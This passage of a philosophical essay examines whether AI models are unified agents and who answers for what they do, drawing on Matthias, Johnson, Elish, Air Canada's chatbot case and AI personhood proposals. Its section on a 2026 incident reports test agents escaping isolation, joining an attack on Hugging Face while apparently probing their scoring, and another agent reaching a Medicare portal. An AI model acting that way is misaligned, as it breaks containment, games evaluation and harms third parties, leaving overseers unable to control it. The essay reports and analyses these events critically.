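*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reached a more sceptical result on a narrower question, whether the social surveys other researchers had given models can show which culture's values the models share. It tested whether the answers stay stable when the survey's design changes, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model take up a particular culture's perspective. The models' stated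 preferences shifted with wording, and the paper concluded that such surveys have significant limitations.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Combining many comparisons can produce a stable ranking even if single answers vary, but only if the errors are random. If a certain wording always pushes the answers the same way, averaging won't remove its effect.

Neither result settles whether the model is one agent. One person may answer differently when a pollster rewords a question, and a thousand separate travellers might all rank cities in the same order. Coherent preferences across Nora's 600 conversations would show that the conversations are alike, as one would expect from their shared weights and instructions, but not that any of them takes account of the rest.

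It is also unclear whose preferences such tests measure. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much it prefers a task. When the model played its usual assistant character, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for a phishing email. When it played an evil character, the same direction was strongly active for phishing. A questionnaire that finds coherent preferences may therefore have measured those of the assistant character, and the same weights would produce a different ranking in another role.

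Both 2025 studies tested models that are now well behind the best. If coherence does increase with scale, newer models may have steadier preferences than either study found, but it would still be unclear whether 1,000 conversations with the same preferences are one agent.

### Unity without a single body

Korsgaard thought that a person has to act as one agent partly because a person has only one body, which can't both go to work and stay in bed. This constraint doesn't apply to the weights. The model can advise a customer to buy insurance in one conversation and, at the same moment, tell someone in another not to bother, and neither has to give way. Shanahan discusses a fictional example from the film *Her* (2013), in which Samantha, an AI, tells the hero, who has fallen in love with her, that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them.

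But Samantha at least knows about her other conversations, whereas the instances of an ordinary chatbot, as Shanahan points out, have no access to one another's memories. So instances that run on the same weights share no body that would make unity necessary, and no point of view that would make it possible. Korsgaard remarks that several copies of a person who don't lead a common life are not one person, and the same applies here.

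Within a single conversation, some of the pressure to resolve conflicts returns. If the customer wants the cheapest flight and also wants to avoid early mornings, Felix has to suggest something. If Felix only chats, she can regenerate the reply and keep both versions, so the conflict needn't end. Once Felix has paid for a ticket, though, she can't get a second one by regenerating the reply. Tools give a conversation something like a body, because the same money can't be spent on both tickets.

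The same thing can happen between conversations. Suppose one of Nora's conversations and one of Felix's both try to book the last seat on a flight. If the airline's computer gives the seat to whichever request arrives first, the conflict ends without anyone deciding it. But if the travel company adds a program that compares the two customers' needs, applies the company's policy and gives one of them the seat, the service as a whole can settle conflicts among its parts. That is roughly what Korsgaard, Rovane, and List and Pettit look for in an agent. Whether there are closer to 1,000 agents or one would therefore depend partly on what engineers connect, and they could change the number without changing the weights.

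Teaching a model to think of itself as a single thing might be an easier way to give it unity. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers train models to identify with one of five things: their weights, a single instance, their whole family of models, a goal or a preference. A self-conception here includes what "I" refers to and a judgement about which operations that referent would survive. The experiment tests whether changing what models state about themselves changes how they tend to behave, and it doesn't assume that they can do anything beyond generating text.

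Such training bears on Korsgaard's view, because she thinks people become unified partly by regarding themselves as one when they choose. It might make a conversation more or less likely to accept an operator closing it. But an instance that says "I am the weights" still has no information about what the other 999 conversations are doing. Copies can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages, if each works out what the others would do. All of Nora's conversations could adopt a rule of never paying without asking the customer first. But such a rule won't settle which of two conversations gets the same last seat. If neither has any information that distinguishes its case from the other's, both will give the seat up or both will try to take it.

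## Who answers for what AI systems do, 2004 to 2026

If the travel company's AI sells the same seat in two conversations, the company will normally have to pay for another flight for the customer left behind, and she doesn't need to know how many agents were involved. But some philosophers argue that when a machine learns as it works, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

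### The responsibility gap

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The user of an ordinary machine has this control because she can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do. She is responsible for damage it causes when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

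Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to the movements of the people who work there. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can say that nobody could have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also can't promise to remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

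Matthias thinks programmers have gradually lost control as their methods changed. They can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program, but they can't tell what a neural network has learned by reading its weights, so they have to test it from outside. Putting a person in charge of each machine wouldn't help, since people use many of these systems because no expert is available or quick enough. Matthias doubts that society will give up these systems, so he concludes that it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

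The gap is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. A dog owner can't predict when her dog will bite, but she knows that dogs bite, so she can keep hers on a lead. Matthias says in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might have to answer for selling it without a proper warning. He also mostly treats blame and legal liability together, although a court can make someone pay even if they did nothing wrong.

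People will still sometimes be harmed even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. A learning machine is a harder case mainly when one company takes the profit and other people bear the losses. Matthias seems to agree, since he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

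### Moral entities but not moral agents

In *Computer systems* (2006), the American philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She thinks they meet four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but fail the other because they have no mental states, or at least no intention to act that comes from being free. She still distinguishes them from stones and storms, because people design a computer system for a purpose, which shapes what it does once it is running. Johnson holds that when somebody acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute, and all deserve moral scrutiny.

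This resembles Latour's citizen-gun, except that Johnson gives the people and the machine different roles. If a program turns down loan applicants from poor districts, critics can fairly call the program unjust, but the bank should answer for it. Language models make the difference less obvious because they can produce fluent explanations and apologies for what they do. Johnson could answer that an apology means little if the system loses nothing by making it.

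Johnson (2014) replied directly to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, arguing that people can choose to use a machine nobody fully controls and still hold someone responsible for it. Under strict liability, for example, a company may have to pay for harm it couldn't have prevented. Johnson understands accountability as a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. Such relationships depend on what people expect of one another, and people can settle those expectations while a technology is still developing. She would keep humans responsible because this pressures developers to make their machines safe.

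Johnson shows that people can always make somebody responsible, but not that they can always do so fairly. An engineer who wrote one of the lift's functions ten years ago could reasonably object to paying for the missed meeting. A manufacturer that sells thousands of lifts and can insure against such losses has less reason to object.

European law now takes roughly this approach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. Courts must take into account a product's ability to go on learning after its sale. The directive closes much of Matthias's gap for injuries, but it does little for the executive waiting for the lift because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

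### The nearest human

A company can also fill the responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

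In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators thought her inattention had probably caused the crash, but they criticised Uber's safety culture too. The software had never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

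Watching the road was Vasquez's job, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had asked her to spend hours monitoring a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and people do that kind of work badly. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning against investigating only the operator.

Believing in distributed agency needn't weaken accountability. Elish starts from the view that many people and devices share control, and concludes that investigators should take more care to establish who is responsible. Bennett began with a similar picture of the 2003 blackout but became less sure whom to blame.

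People may also shift blame onto the machine. In experiments published in *PLOS ONE* in December 2024, Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul asked people about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as adding racist tags to photographs. Some participants read about an AI with a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants blamed an AI more when they thought it had a humanlike mind. They also blamed the company less if they had to divide the blame among everyone involved, but not if they rated each party separately.

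A judge who divides damages between defendants does much the same thing as the participants who had a fixed amount of blame to share out, but a regulator who fines a company doesn't have to decide how much of the blame the software deserves. The experiments also tested humanlike descriptions, which isn't quite the same as calling a program an agent.

Isam Faik, who studies digital innovation at Western University in Canada, made a broader claim at a conference in 2026. According to Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World*, he said that people who attribute agency to machines also give them responsibility, which makes accountability diffuse. Joo's results support him only where more blame for one party means less for another. But some people may want accountability to be diffuse. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2024), observes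 that people who credit AI with all sorts of powers have very different motives, including selling it and escaping regulation or tax.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site stated that the airline didn't give the discount after a trip, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

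Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

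The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot was an agent in any philosophical sense, and finding that it was one wouldn't have helped Air Canada. An employee at the ticket desk is certainly an agent, but the airline would still have been responsible if she had given the same advice. So calling a program an agent doesn't by itself release the company that uses it from responsibility.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but California later wrote a similar rule into law. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.

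### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, published a report on it and later paused some of its training for two weeks.

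On Bennett's view, an assemblage carried out the attack. It included the agents, the scoring system, the barriers that failed to separate them, OpenAI's staff and Hugging Face's own computers. Listing all of these is a good way to find things to fix. If the agents were trying to find out how the scoring worked, the test's design is as much a part of the explanation as the agents are. But the list puts OpenAI, which ran the test, alongside the victim's computers, and OpenAI owes an explanation for the attack that Hugging Face doesn't.

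List and Pettit would ask whether the 700 formed a group agent, with shared beliefs and aims and a way of acting on them together. A procedure for dividing up work and settling disagreements would be better evidence of this than exchanging messages, which isn't enough because spectators at a football match do it too. OpenAI meets the conditions much more clearly, since it set up the test, could stop it and could report on it afterwards.

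Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that machines aren't responsible for their choices because their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind them. That seems too simple here, because probably no one at OpenAI wanted the agents to study the scoring by attacking another company. A more practical reason not to hold the 700 responsible as a group is that the group had no money to pay damages and wouldn't be around to keep a promise.

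If agents are discrete, each of the 700 did its own part, and about 500 others stayed out. Talking about "the swarm" hides this difference. If all 1,200 ran on the same weights, anyone who treats the weights as the agent must say that one agent both joined the attack and didn't. Counting each running instance as an agent avoids this problem and lets investigators ask what distinguished those that joined. Each instance could steer towards a goal, and METR could study its reasoning, but nobody expected any of them to apologise to Hugging Face or repair the damage.

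None of these readings excuses OpenAI, because it chose to run the test and was responsible for containing it. The company also answered for its own conduct in October 2026, after one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told a parliamentary hearing that its response had been "not good enough".

This is accountability in Johnson's sense, because the company had to explain its conduct to people who could question and judge it. But OpenAI was criticising its own response, not what the agent had done, and a company can admit to handling an incident badly without accepting liability for it.

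### Should the law be human-centric?

A stated aim of the EU's AI Act is to promote "human-centric" AI. In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Krištofík (2026) argues that this aim rests on an outdated humanism. The European Commission's expert group, whose guidelines informed the Act, gave human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status". Krištofík identifies this human being as the liberal subject, a rational individual who makes the choices and uses the machine only as an instrument. Floridi, a member of the group, called the human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

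Krištofík's main example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems once the delayed rules for them apply. He thinks it assumes that a person can understand and control the system, although many systems are too opaque for that. He would treat oversight as the work of a whole network, supported by transparency duties for developers, continuous monitoring and wider understanding among the people involved. He would also protect the environment for its own sake and ask which people the Act's idea of "the human" leaves out. In his view, giving up the opposition between human and machine would protect human values better.

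Some of this is sensible. An official who has to approve hundreds of a program's recommendations every day could easily become a moral crumple zone, and stricter duties for developers would relieve some of the pressure on her. But those duties would still fall on people and companies. A network can't pay a fine or appear at a hearing, so somebody has to decide which of its members must do what. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, by people who can intervene or stop the system, and people can do that even if they depend on others in all the ways Braidotti describes.

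Krištofík also borrows Floridi's idea that everything with an informational character has equal inherent value. A regulator who took this literally couldn't explain why a patient matters more than the database that holds her records.

There is a good case for keeping the law human-centric about who has to answer, whatever one thinks about whom it should protect. Legislators could better protect rivers, animals and neglected groups of people and still demand answers only from humans and their organisations. A manager who might lose her job, or a company that might have to pay damages, has a reason to prevent harm. When a program refuses someone a benefit, she needs a person who can listen to her, reconsider and reverse the decision. Krištofík cites a study which found that accountability improved when courts built AI fully into their work instead of treating it as an outside tool. That finding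 is a reason to change how judges use AI, but judges must still answer for their judgments.

### Ships, rivers and ownerless programs

Krištofík sets legal personhood aside, but other writers think it could solve a practical problem. A legal person is anything that can have its own legal rights or duties, as companies long have. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. An AI might make contracts and pay damages without having a vote, and nobody would first have to establish whether it was conscious.

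They are especially concerned about a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it causes harm, the claimant may have nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hides behind a chain of companies.

Another precedent is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people might similarly come to feel they have duties towards an AI that had kept their community's history and taught their children for generations.

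| Entity | Purpose of treating it as a person | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | To pay claims when the owner is out of reach | The owner, if he comes to court |
| Whanganui River | To protect it and respect Māori ties to it | Two guardians, one chosen by Māori and one by the government |
| Ownerless program | To give courts something to sanction | Possibly nobody |

Neither the ship nor the river has to be an answerable agent. The ship doesn't have to explain why it hit the pier, and guardians speak for the river, much as Callon's researchers spoke for the scallops. American courts can also proceed against a thing without calling it a person, as in *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania* (1965), a Supreme Court case over a car that had carried untaxed liquor. So a court might be able to seize a program's money or shut down its servers without granting it personhood, though an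 ownerless program is a worse target than a ship if it has nothing worth seizing.

It would be simpler to require every AI to have a registered owner or guardian. Leibo and colleagues object that owners will say they couldn't foresee what their programs did, and that some will die or hide. Legislators can reject the excuse about foresight, as California has done. Dead or hidden owners are a harder problem, although the program still needs somebody's servers and a language model. Leibo and colleagues point out that a small number of identifiable companies train the base models, but this helps less when anyone can download the weights.

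They also propose a modern version of the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master could give a slave to do business with. The master's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An AI agent's owner could likewise deposit money to cover damage the agent causes, but if the deposit also limits what she owes, she has a reason to keep it small.

The Roman comparison is uncomfortable too, because it recalls the Virginia slave laws that Douglass attacked. Giving an AI duties without rights seems acceptable only if it has no interests, so the question of consciousness is harder to set aside than Leibo and colleagues suggest.

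### Telling one agent from another

To punish an AI agent, a court must be able to find it again. People can't easily change their bodies, but a program can copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes an indebted company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. The first gives each agent a permanent, non-transferable identifier. A registrar would check the agent's code and operator, and the agent might forfeit a deposit if it broke the rules. The second lets an agent operate only while it has a recognised place among supervisors, colleagues and an organisation. The organisation could also face penalties if the agent did harm.

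Making an agent's identity depend on its relationships draws on Confucian ethics, though Braidotti might also approve. This would give agents a reason to watch one another, but only if penalties affect how they behave. Engineers could train them to avoid losing money or access, but some might learn to avoid detection instead.

Leibo and colleagues treat the agent as an interaction history together with its data, tools and connecting code, rather than as the underlying model. At the travel company, that would mean roughly 1,000 agents, and registering each one wouldn't always stop a mistake from happening again. If Felix overcharges a customer because of a fault in the weights, cancelling that conversation's registration leaves the fault in the other 999. Carmakers recall every car with a faulty design for the same reason. A register of agents would therefore also have to record which model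 and instructions each agent uses.

In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also bars public authorities from recognising land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons, so it would exclude a river like the Whanganui. House Bill 469, which Ohio legislators introduced in 2025, would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and make humans responsible for the harm AI causes.

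A legislature can't make a system nonsentient by declaring it so, but it can keep companies responsible without knowing whether the system is sentient. These laws prevent a company from passing its liabilities to a program that the state recognises as a person, but they don't specify who is liable when a program has no owner. Someone harmed by such a program in Utah would probably have to sue the company that rented it servers or supplied its model, and persuade a court that the company owed them a duty of care.
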